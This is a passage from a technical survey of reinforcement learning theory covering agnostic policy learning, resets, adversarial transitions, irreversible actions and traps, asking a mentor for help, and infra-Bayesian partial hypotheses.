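No one knows exactly which classes an online agent can learn. *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, a note on a problem from Li's thesis, asks whether on the order of $\varepsilon^{-O(\log C_{\text{span}}(\Pi))}$ episodes are always enough, up to factors polynomial in $H$, $\ln|\Pi|$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$. This bound would be consistent with the combination locks and still be far better than trying every policy. The question was open in March 2026. The note also states that polynomially many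 episodes are enough if the class allows any combination of rules for the individual steps. The difficult classes are those that link the rules for different steps, as a neural network does when it uses the same weights at every step.

### Policy classes and value functions

The spanning capacity describes the worst environment, so an agent might need fewer samples in an easier one. Coverability is a common measure of how easy an environment is. It is the smallest number $C$ such that, at each step, a single distribution over states gives every state at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. If $C$ is small, data from a few well-chosen starting points would cover every state the policies might reach. The spanning capacity is essentially the largest value of $C$ over all environments.

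Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that an agent cannot generally take advantage of low coverability. In their example, coverability is only 2 and the agent has a full simulator, but a deterministic algorithm that outputs a policy from the class still needs a number of samples exponential in $H$.

The example is another combination lock. Each step has a good and a bad hidden state, and the agent starts in the good one. The correct action keeps it there, while a wrong action moves it to the bad one for the rest of the episode. The agent gets a reward only if it makes no mistakes. It sees one of a vast number of images that belong to the hidden state, not the state itself. The policy class consists of all $2^H$ fixed sequences of actions.

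The coverability is 2 because an equal mixture of good and bad images would cover everything the policies can reach. But the agent cannot find such a mixture. With 20 steps, each later step has about a million good images and a trillion bad ones, so almost every image the agent might pick for a query is bad. It can also return to images it has already seen, but it cannot recognise a good one without playing all the remaining actions correctly.

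This exponential requirement holds even though the class contains an optimal policy. The class is also "policy complete", which means that whatever policy the agent follows later, the class contains a rule that picks the best current action in every state. Such a class can still contain no information about what the images mean.

Value-based methods can do better here. An algorithm from 2024 uses a simulator and a class $\mathcal F$ of value functions that contains the optimal one. It needs a number of samples polynomial in the coverability, the horizon and $\ln|\mathcal F|$. In the lock, the optimal value function distinguishes good images from bad ones, so a million candidates including it would contribute a factor of only about 14.

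However, the value-based method starts with more information. A class that allowed every way of dividing the images into good and bad would have a size doubly exponential in $H$, so its logarithm would still be exponential. The value-based method is fast only if the designer has already excluded nearly all of these divisions but kept the right one. Agnostic learning was meant to avoid this kind of realizability assumption.

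Realizability matters just as much when the agent can ask for an expert's value of any action in any state, a setting Li considers. If the expert's policy belongs to $\Pi$, a known algorithm needs a number of samples that is polynomial in $\ln|\Pi|$, $A$ and $H$ and does not depend on the spanning capacity. If it does not, the number can be at least proportional to the spanning capacity. The expert's answers may then be correct but of little use, because no policy in $\Pi$ can follow them in every state.

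### Starting from the middle of an episode

In the lock with images, the agent could not find good states to learn from. Some training set-ups provide such states. Under "$\mu$-resets", the agent can start at any step from a random state drawn from a given distribution $\mu$, which covers the states the policies might reach. A robot's trainers might, for example, place it in various positions around a room.

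Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, a 2003 algorithm, uses such starts to learn backwards. It chooses a rule for the last step, then, given that choice, the best rule for the step before it, and so on. If $\mu$ has good coverage and the class is policy complete, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the horizon. Without completeness, the rule that looks best on average for a late step may be bad in the states that matter, and the errors can multiply from step to step.

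Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this in the agnostic case. They add "distractor" states to the lock, which $\mu$ includes but the agent can never reach from the normal start. A quarter of the random starts are good states, a quarter are distractors and half are bad states. The correct sequence of actions earns 1 from a good state and 0 from a distractor. Changing only the last action reverses these rewards. Bad states give a reward with probability 1/2. Every sequence therefore earns 1/2 on average from a random start, so the agent learns nothing about which one is correct. In this example the class does not contain an optimal policy, because the best last action in a distractor state is the opposite of the best one in a good state.

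*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) settled the remaining case, in which the class contains an optimal policy but is not complete, with help from the language model GPT 5.6 Pro. The number of samples needed can still be exponential in $H$ if $\mu$ only has to cover the overall distribution of states that each policy produces, but it is exponential only in $\sqrt H$ if $\mu$ also has to cover the next-state distribution after every state and action.

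The algorithm that achieves the second result learns in blocks of about $\sqrt H$ steps. It plays random actions within a block and uses reweighting, so errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. Suppose there are two actions and 100 steps, and errors at most double at each boundary. With ten blocks of ten steps, reweighting multiplies the number of samples needed by $2^{10}$. Errors can grow by a factor of $2^9$ across the nine boundaries, which multiplies the number of samples by another $2^{18}$ because that number grows with the square of the desired accuracy. The total factor is $2^{28}$, or about 270 million, compared with $2^{100}$ for plain reweighting over the whole episode. Li also proved that no algorithm can reduce the exponent below order $\sqrt H$ in general.

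Krishnamurthy and colleagues had a more positive result for "hybrid resets", where the agent has $\mu$-resets and can also return to any state it has seen. They assume that the states are images of a limited number of hidden situations, as in the locks. Their algorithm takes a sample of images from $\mu$ and works backwards from the last step. To find out where an action leads, it returns to the resulting image several times, runs a few test policies from there, and looks for images in the sample from which these policies earn about the same reward. This produces a small table of transitions and rewards in which every policy in the class has nearly its true value. The amount of data it needs is polynomial in the number of hidden situations, the coverage of $\mu$, $H$ and $\ln|\Pi|$, even if no policy in the class is optimal.

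The table gives the worst-case cost for each form of access when coverage is good.

| Access | Any class | Class with an optimal policy | Complete class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start only | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Simulator | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| $\mu$-resets | exponential | exponential in $H$ or $\sqrt H$ | polynomial |
| Hybrid resets | polynomial with few hidden situations | polynomial with few hidden situations | polynomial |

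Another way to avoid needing exponentially many samples is to assume that any policy which small changes cannot improve much is already close to the best in the class. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) make this assumption for convex classes in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, and obtain sample bounds for methods that improve a policy gradually, including policy mirror descent. The assumption is weaker than the usual ones on completeness and coverability, but whether it holds still depends on the environment as well as the class. It fails in the combination lock, where small changes to a wrong sequence usually make no difference.

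### Rewards that change over time

All these results assume that the process stays the same, so that old episodes are evidence about new ones. If the rewards change arbitrarily but the transitions do not, an agent can still have low regret.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour proved this for a process that runs continuously for $T$ steps, with transition probabilities that the agent knows. In each step the agent acts, and the environment then reveals the current cost of every action in every state. A warehouse manager might be in this position if deliveries affect the stock predictably but prices follow no known pattern. *Relax but stay in control* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2018) derives the same algorithm from a more general framework. The algorithm's expected regret is of order $\sqrt T$ against the best stationary policy, the best fixed rule for choosing an action based on the current state.

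The algorithm runs a separate copy of Hedge in every state. It uses the known transitions to calculate each action's relative value, which includes the effect on later losses if the agent continues with its current policy. Hedge receives these values rather than the immediate losses, because an action with a low immediate loss may lead to a state where losses are high. The difference between the long-run losses of two policies equals the difference between the relative values of their actions, averaged over the states that one of them visits. Therefore, if every copy of Hedge has low regret, the agent as a whole does too.

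The comparison includes the effects of a policy's own actions, as policy regret does. The agent can make it because it knows the transitions and sees all the costs, so it can calculate the cost any policy would have incurred. The environment must also choose the costs without regard to the agent's actions. Guan and colleagues compare the agent only with policies that have a single long-run distribution over states, so the starting state has no lasting effect on a comparator's average cost. Hedge also changes its probabilities slowly, which gives the process time to settle.

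Later algorithms do not need to know the transitions in advance or see the losses of actions not taken. Their regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring the horizon and logarithmic factors.

### Transitions that change over time

Changing transitions are much harder to handle, even with few states. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) uses a combination lock with two states per step, one on the right track and one on the wrong track. The correct sequence of actions is the same in every episode, but the adversary changes which state is on the right track. Seeing the state therefore does not help the agent, just as seeing a new image did not help in the earlier lock. With $H$ steps, the problem is as hard as choosing among $2^H$ slot machines, one of which is slightly better than the rest. For 20 steps, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes about 100 million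 episodes, ignoring constants. Plain reweighting needed a similar number of episodes with fixed transitions and very many states.

Earlier algorithms had regret of order $\sqrt T + C$, where $C$ measures how much the transitions change in total. This is a good result if changes are rare, but if they happen in every episode, $C$ grows as fast as $T$. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proved that sublinear regret is possible even then, as long as the adversary fixes all the transitions and losses in advance. For $S$ states per step, the regret is of order

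$$\sqrt{(SA)^H\, T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on the main term. With 10 states, two actions and 20 steps, $(SA)^H$ is about $10^{26}$, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of episodes.

This is partly because the agent is compared with a stronger class of policies. When transitions vary, the best fixed policy may need to use earlier states, because they can reveal which transitions are in force. In one example by Wang and colleagues, two sets of transitions alternate over five episodes. The agent reaches the same state under both but needs action 0 under one set and action 1 under the other. A policy that uses only the current state fails in two of the five episodes, while one that also uses the previous state never fails. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the agent with all policies that can use the whole history of the episode.

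If the environment reveals the complete transitions and losses after each episode, the main obstacle is computation. The agent can then calculate how every policy would have done and use Hedge to choose among them. With 10 states per step, 20 steps and two actions, there are $2^{200}$ deterministic policies that use only the current state and step. The natural logarithm of this number is about 139, so if each episode's loss is between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret over 10,000 episodes is at most about 830, an average of 0.08 per episode. But no computer can store $2^{200}$ weights. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved in 2013 that sublinear regret is computationally hard in this setting, which suggests that a running time exponential in the episode length $H$ may be unavoidable.

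The problem is easier if the adversary controls the transitions at only a small number of steps, $\Lambda$. The exponential part of the regret bound then depends on $A^\Lambda$ instead of $A^H$. With two actions and three adversarial steps out of 20, this factor is 8 instead of about a million. The algorithm that achieves this bound, with regret measured against policies that use only the current state, is computationally inefficient, and it is not known whether a fast one exists.

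## Environments with irreversible actions

An agent can use what it learns from a mistake only if it can still recover from that mistake. Earlier guarantees ensured this by assuming that opponents forget past actions or that episodes restart. Without such assumptions, no agent can guarantee low regret, even if it considers only two environments and one of them is the true one.

### Heaven and hell

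The standard example, which goes back to Hutter, has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and two environments. In environment $\mu_1$, playing $\alpha$ in the first round leads to hell, where every reward is 0, and playing $\beta$ leads to heaven, where every reward is 1. In environment $\mu_2$, the actions are swapped. Actions after the first round have no effect.

Suppose a policy plays $\alpha$ first with probability $p$. Over $m$ rounds its regret is $pm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_2$. These sum to $m$, so every policy has an average regret of at least one half per round in at least one of the environments. Choosing the first action with a fair coin gives exactly one half in both. Realizability doesn't help, since a Bayesian agent that gives both environments equal weight expects half a point per round whatever it does. The opponent that made low policy regret impossible also punished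 an unlucky first action forever.

Poland and Hutter describe a variant in which the agent can leave hell. One expert always prays and the other always curses. A single curse sends the agent to hell, and an agent in hell in round $t$ can return to heaven by praying for $t$ rounds in a row. An agent that stopped cursing after the first few rounds would soon be back in heaven for good, with little total regret. But Follow or Explore (FoE) never stops exploring, and it almost surely ends up in hell permanently.

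Suppose both experts are active from the start and FoE is in hell after 1,000 rounds. To leave, it must pray for 1,000 rounds without interruption. It explores about 160 times during those rounds, and each time it is as likely to pick the cursing expert as the praying one. The chance that it never picks the cursing expert is below $10^{-36}$, and each failure lengthens the prayer required. The periods for which FoE gives an expert control grow far too slowly to help.

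### Judging the agent from where it stands

One response is to ignore past mistakes and ask only whether the agent eventually makes the best of its situation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, made this precise. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and rescale the discount weights of all future rounds so that they add up to one. A policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

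$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

on the histories that $\pi$ itself produces. The strong version requires this with probability one. The weak version requires only that the average gap over the first $t$ rounds goes to zero, and a version "in mean" requires it of the expected gap.

Both values start from the same history, so an agent that has entered an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. In the heaven-and-hell example, every policy is asymptotically optimal.

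In richer classes the standard is still hard to meet, because the agent has to keep exploring. Suppose the action "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" always earns 0. An agent following a deterministic policy that is strongly optimal here must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". But another computable environment may look the same until the agent has played "down" a certain number of times in a row, and then pay 1 for "down" forever. If the required run is longer than any the agent still plays, it never finds the reward. Lattimore and Hutter used this argument to prove that, for computable discount weights, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments.

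The weak version is possible under geometric discounting, where the weights shrink by a constant factor per round, but no computable deterministic policy achieves it. An environment could simulate such a policy and reward only the action the policy doesn't take. If the discount weights are $1/(k(k+1))$, no deterministic policy achieves the weak version, computable or not. With these weights, how far the agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age, so each proper exploration takes up a fixed share of its life.

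Bayes-optimal agents fail instead because they stop exploring. Suppose action 0 always earns 1/2, while action 1 earns 0 up to some unknown round and 1 afterwards. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works through a case with a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior probability of one half that action 1 never earns 1. At the start, trying action 1 once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a trial in round 100 fails, the probability that action 1 will never earn 1 rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from action 0.

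Orseau's negative result shows that no prior over all computable environments avoids this. Leike's proof uses an environment where the safe action earns 1/2 and exploring leads to a long run of zeros, which grows longer over time. If the agent explored infinitely often, its value at those moments would approach zero, and so would its estimate of that value, because a Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy. But the true environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w_\mu$. The agent therefore always expects at least $w_\mu/2$ from the best available policy, which contradicts an estimate close to zero. So it stops exploring at some point, and it then loses 1/2 in every environment that improves afterwards.

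Randomised agents can do better. Thompson sampling draws one environment from the posterior, follows the optimal policy for it over the period that carries most of the discount weight, and then draws again. Leike proved that this is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, that environment loses posterior weight when the actual rewards are lower. Environments that predict too little lose weight whenever the agent draws a better one and earns more than they predicted. Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it never stops making experiments that lose reward. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more, and proves that it is strongly asymptotically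 optimal when its horizon is bounded. This is compatible with the earlier impossibility proof, which covers only deterministic policies.

### Why thorough exploration is fatal

An agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues proved this for the class of all computable environments, assuming that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. The result for strongly optimal agents is general: any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. They call losing the ability to self-destruct incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

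Suppose the agent tries some plan only finitely often in a recurring situation, say seven times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so in the second it keeps passing up a far better option and is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

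Suppose that destruction stays accessible, meaning that in some recurring situation a certain plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The agent survives $n$ separate attempts at the plan with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 0.7%.

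A slightly weaker theorem covers weakly optimal agents. Thompson sampling and Inq have the same outcome even if the true environment contains a heaven. This changes how we should interpret Orseau's result. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for a Bayesian agent to decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk.

Bounds on the number of errors have a similar flaw. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent that can destroy itself can satisfy such a bound by doing so, because it then makes no more suboptimal choices. They suggest an agent that first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. This rule can exclude the best action, and in the heaven and hell example it excludes both actions.

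### Environments that forgive mistakes

Another response is to assume that the agent can always recover. Leike calls an environment $\mu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0$$

where $\pi_\mu^*$ is the optimal policy. Imagine one agent that acts optimally from the start and another that follows the worst possible policy until round $t$ and acts optimally from then on. The condition says that the difference between their prospects at round $t$ vanishes as $t$ grows. In heaven and hell the difference is always 1.

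An agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the discount weights meet certain conditions. Asymptotic optimality in mean ensures that the agent eventually does about as well as possible from its position. In a recoverable environment, that position is about as good as if the agent had never made a mistake. The conditions on the discount weights extend the result from discounted value to ordinary total reward. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class, though the theorem gives no rate.

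Whether an environment is recoverable in Leike's sense depends partly on the discount weights. Suppose recovery always takes 100 rounds without reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, those rounds account for 63% of the agent's remaining value at any age, so the environment is not recoverable. With weights of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, so the same 100 rounds account for about 5% of its remaining value in round one million and 0.5% in round 100 million. But the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age, or a policy that explores for a constant share of the agent's life could still count as optimal.

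Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, study long-run average reward without discounting. They require environments to allow fast recovery from mistakes. After any $k$ actions, however bad, an agent that now learns the truth must be able to match the reward of one that acted optimally all along, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. They call such environments value-stable. For any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the best possible average reward in every member. It acts on one hypothesis at a time and regularly tests others that predict higher reward. These tests do not lower the long-run average because the reward lost in recovering from them shrinks relative to the time the agent has been acting.

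If recovery from mistakes is possible but slow, there may be no agent that achieves the best long-run average reward in every environment of a class. Ryabko and Hutter construct environments in which action $a$ always earns 1. Action $b$ earns 2 if the agent's longest unbroken run of $b$ exceeds the number of times it has played $a$, and that number is at least $s$. Otherwise $b$ earns nothing. Each value of $s$ gives a different environment, and in one further environment $b$ never earns anything. To succeed for every $s$, an agent has to keep making runs of $b$ that are longer than the total number of times it has played $a$. In the environment where $b$ never earns anything, its average reward drops below 1/2 at the end of every such run, while always playing $a$ would give an average of 1.

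The hell with ever longer penance has the same slow recovery, since leaving it in round $k$ takes $k$ rounds. But a class with slow recovery can still be learnable. If the agent knows the rules of that hell and is unsure only which action is the prayer, it can find out in one trial, while the penance is still short.

Ryabko and Hutter offer a weaker target for environments with traps, the average reward that remains attainable after any finite sequence of actions. Under a corresponding stability condition, some policy reaches at least this level in every environment of a countable class. The guarantee is zero in the original example, but it would be 0.3 if hell gave a reward of 0.3 per round.

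### Leaving traps out of the class

Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning exclude traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two ways to do this. Some bounds assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the environment after each one or compare the agent only with a policy that takes over at the start of the current episode. Under that comparison, an agent that fell into a trap in episode 3 has no regret in episode 4, because the other policy also starts in the trap. Algorithms built for such bounds usually explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across.

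Assuming that every action can be undone is acceptable for a program that learns in a simulator. In a spaceship or an operating theatre, the assumption is false in the cases that matter most. Most false assumptions about noise make an algorithm somewhat worse, but this one may make it fail completely.

Even when traps are excluded, an agent with a very large hypothesis class can have high regret. A short program combined with an $n$-bit password can describe a world that rewards the agent only for entering that password. There are $2^n$ such worlds, and a prior that favours short programs gives them substantial total weight because the program without the password is short. None of them contains a trap if the agent may keep guessing. But regret compares the agent with a comparator that knows the password, and the agent needs about 550 billion guesses on average to find a 40-bit password.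 One proposed remedy is to separate the structured part of each hypothesis from its arbitrary data and let the comparator know only the structure, so that it has to guess the password too.

### Asking for help

An agent that can't safely find out which actions are dangerous may be able to learn this from an advisor. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

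The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It proceeds as follows:

1. At regular intervals, draw a hypothesis according to its current probability and adopt the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, none of the hypotheses treats it as a trap, and the agent takes it.
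3. Otherwise, delegate the action and update the probabilities on what the advisor does.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has become too small.

In the heaven and hell example, the agent needs to delegate only once, because a sane advisor goes to heaven. In general, the agent has to do more than copy the advisor, because if no action is a trap, an advisor that acts at random counts as sane, and an agent that always delegated to it would have linear regret.

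An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ has an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. Kosoy proved that total regret grows like the horizon to the power 3/4 and the number of delegations like its fourth root. For a horizon of 100 million rounds, regret is of order one million and delegations of order 100, before constants, which can be large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and non-fatal errors that lose little reward, the regret bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 55 million rounds, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is one.

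The theorem covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states, and it requires the true combination of environment and advisor to be on the list. The designer must also fix the discount factor in advance. The strongest assumption is probably that the advisor recognises every trap in every state, including those that no person has ever seen.

Cohen and colleagues extended the idea to all computable environments. Their agent, Mentee, defers to its mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so this probability goes to zero. If the mentor's policy is in the agent's class and the agent's horizon is bounded, Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

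Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells with scattered rewards and traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points every round from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. It earned more on average than the mentor, and more than Thompson sampling and Inq, which both fell into traps while exploring. But Mentee's guarantee doesn't make it safe, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's actual position. The guarantee would still hold if Mentee were in a trap, and Mentee may enter one while acting on its own.

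In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. It can ask a mentor for help, and its regret is the mentor's performance minus its own. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, while the number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than $T$.

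Matching the mentor's safety requires much more than sublinear regret. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's risk is $1/\sqrt T$ in each of $T$ rounds. The risks add up to $\sqrt T$, which is sublinear, but with 10,000 rounds, the agent takes a 1% risk in each and survives them all with probability of about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. To match the mentor, the agent must make its total risk go to zero as $T$ grows.

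An agent cannot learn to act safely on its own if the mentor's answers never carry over to new situations. If every round then presents a new choice between a safe and a fatal action, each choice the agent makes alone halves its chance of survival. If the mentor instead follows one of 1,000 known deterministic policies, the agent can ask whenever the remaining candidates lead to different actions and otherwise take the action they share. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so the agent asks at most 999 questions and always acts as the mentor would. This solution still assumes realizability, but the agent's candidates must include the mentor's policy instead of the true environment.

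### Average regret and the dispute over realism

An agent without a mentor can accept that it will fail in some environments and try to keep its average regret low under a prior. If $\mu_1$ has a probability of 0.9 in the heaven-and-hell example, playing $\beta$ gives an average regret of 0.1 per round. Minimising average regret is the same as maximising Bayes-optimal value, so a poor prior, such as a dogmatic one, can still do harm. Average regret can become small only if the prior gives little weight to traps that the agent can't recognise in time. Kosoy's theorem also starts from an average over equally likely hypotheses, and extending it to the worst case multiplies the bound by the number of hypotheses.

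Some critics consider regret bounds unrealistic for any generally intelligent agent. They argue that no real-world action can be completely undone, so nobody can be sure that an action the agent takes on its own is optimal. In their view, only an agent that consulted an optimal teacher about every action could have a guarantee, and such an agent would be useless. They also doubt that finite Markov decision processes capture what is hard about general intelligence.

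Defenders reply that an average bound needs only some actions to be approximately reversible, and that many real-world actions are. They expect any rational way of handling irreversible actions to lead to mathematical conditions, some of which will resemble regret bounds. They regard finite processes as a natural place to start. They also see regret bounds for priors without traps as a test that any serious algorithm should pass, though passing it would not be enough.

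The critics are right about worst-case bounds for an agent without help, as the heaven and hell example proves, but they overstate how much teaching an agent needs. Kosoy's agent delegates less and less often, and its advisor only has to be safe and occasionally optimal. Human upbringing is similar. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of traps, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck, until it can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

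Suppose action $a$ always earns 1/2. In one world action $b$ always earns 1, and in another it leads to hell. An agent with sublinear regret in the harmless world must eventually play $b$. Until then the two worlds look the same, so it also plays $b$ in the dangerous one. No single policy can therefore pass the proposed test in the harmless world and avoid hell in the dangerous one, so the test is reasonable only for a method that takes a prior as input. Over a long life, such a method should try $b$ if the harmless world is more likely than the dangerous one, and otherwise never play it.

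## Regret against the guaranteed value of partial descriptions

Every hypothesis so far has been a complete environment, which assigns a probability to each possible observation. People usually need much less. Someone who knows that a hot stove burns can avoid touching it without a model of tomorrow's weather. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis describes part of the world and leaves the rest unspecified, and the agent tries to get at least the value that the best true hypothesis guarantees. This weakens the realizability assumption, because the hypothesis class only has to contain a true partial description.

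### Credal sets and worst-case value

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the agent considers possible without giving them weights. The agent judges a choice by its worst-case value, which is the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this with Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays 100 dollars if the ball drawn has the named colour. People usually value a bet on the first urn more, whichever colour they name. No single prior explains this, because the values of the red and black bets on the second urn would have to add up to 100 dollars, so they couldn't both be worth less than 50. An agent that considers every probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 possible values each of these bets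 at 40 dollars.

A partial hypothesis $H$ assigns a credal set $H(a)$ to each action $a$. When the agent takes that action, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set, and the distribution may change from round to round in response to everything that has happened. One can imagine an adversary that makes this choice, although the adversary only stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The guaranteed value of $H$ is

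$$V_H = \max_a \min_{\mu \in H(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r]$$

and the regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

$$T\,V_H - \min_{\nu}\, \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]$$

The minimum runs over all environments $\nu$ consistent with $H$, those where every outcome comes from a distribution in the credal set for the action taken. If each credal set contains a single distribution, $H$ is an ordinary bandit and this is ordinary regret.

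Several hypotheses may be true of the same world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an agent with low regret for every hypothesis in its class earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

The agent may randomize its actions. In the coin example, an agent that knows nothing about the tosses can guarantee only 0 points by always guessing heads. By guessing at random, it can guarantee an average of half a point per round, provided each toss is independent of the guess in that round. An agent that guesses at random therefore does better on average on the alternating tosses than the Bayes-optimal agent, which was wrong in every round.

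### An example with two arms

Suppose a hypothesis allows the mean reward of arm A to be anything from 0.4 to 0.9 in each round, but fixes the mean reward of arm B at 0.5. Arm A guarantees a mean reward of only 0.4 and arm B guarantees 0.5, so the guaranteed value of the hypothesis is 0.5 per round. An agent that always plays B earns this value in expectation and has no regret against it.

Now suppose A actually pays 0.9 every round. Over a million rounds, always playing B earns 500,000, while always playing A would earn 900,000. The agent still has no regret under the hypothesis, but its external regret against the two fixed arms is 400,000. EXP3, whose external regret over this many rounds with two actions is at most about 3,100, would earn at least 896,900. If A instead paid 0.4 every round, EXP3 would earn at least 496,900, which is nearly the value the hypothesis guarantees.

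The new standard is stricter if the class contains more hypotheses. The hypothesis that A always gives a reward of at least 0.8 is true here, so if the class contains it, an agent with low regret for the whole class must earn about 0.8 per round. But if no hypothesis in the class describes A's high rewards, the agent may ignore them forever.

### Why such bandits are learnable

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of acting makes the average regret go to zero for every hypothesis in the class. Any class of bandits with credal sets and finitely many arms is learnable, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* outlines a proof. The agent keeps trying every arm in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, and in the other rounds it plays the arm with the highest average reward so far.

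1. Let $H$ be a true hypothesis and $a^*$ the arm with the highest guaranteed reward, $V_H$. Whenever the agent plays $a^*$, its expected reward is at least $V_H$, whatever happened before. A version of the law of large numbers that allows changing distributions then implies that the average reward from $a^*$ eventually stays above $V_H - \varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$.
2. From then on, the agent plays another arm only to explore or because that arm's average is at least as high.
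3. Consider the last time the agent chose a given arm for its high average. Up to that point, the arm had earned more than $V_H - \varepsilon$ per play, and all later plays were exploration. Adding up the arms shows that the agent earns at least about $V_H - \varepsilon$ per round, apart from an initial period and the shrinking share of exploration.

The agent never uses $H$ in choosing its actions, so the argument covers all true hypotheses at once.

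Choosing the arm with the best record fails against an opponent if regret is measured against fixed arms, because the opponent can make every guess the agent makes wrong. It succeeds here because regret is measured against the value a hypothesis guarantees, which is a lower standard. If the world can always make either guess wrong, every hypothesis consistent with it guarantees nothing for either guess.

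An agent with low external regret also has low regret in this sense. In every round, $a^*$ would have had an expected reward of at least $V_H$, so an agent that nearly matches the best fixed arm earns nearly $V_H$ per round. When there are only a few arms and actions have no lasting effects, partial hypotheses therefore add nothing to what EXP3 guarantees. They become useful when actions have lasting effects or there are too many actions to compare one by one.

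A hypothesis can describe later effects by including hidden states and a credal set for the next state after each state and action. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates after the agent has cooperated, but is otherwise unpredictable. A hypothesis without states must allow for defection in every round, so it guarantees only the loss of 2 from mutual defection. A hypothesis with two states, one for each possible previous move by the agent, guarantees a loss of 1 per round after the first, because the agent can always cooperate. Kosoy proved that such hypotheses are learnable if there are finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. The second condition excludes traps, which are as much of a problem here as elsewhere because every ordinary environment is also a partial hypothesis.

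In a Bayesian version of the theory, the agent has a prior over partial hypotheses and maximizes the weighted average of their worst-case values. If the class is learnable and every hypothesis has positive weight, this agent also learns the class, much as in the self-optimizing theorem.

### Many possible actions

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city chooses how long its traffic lights stay red and green. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and other drivers cross both roads. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected number of crossings are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema trips is unpredictable and may depend on the weather, the films or the light settings. A hypothesis specifies the two constants but not the split.

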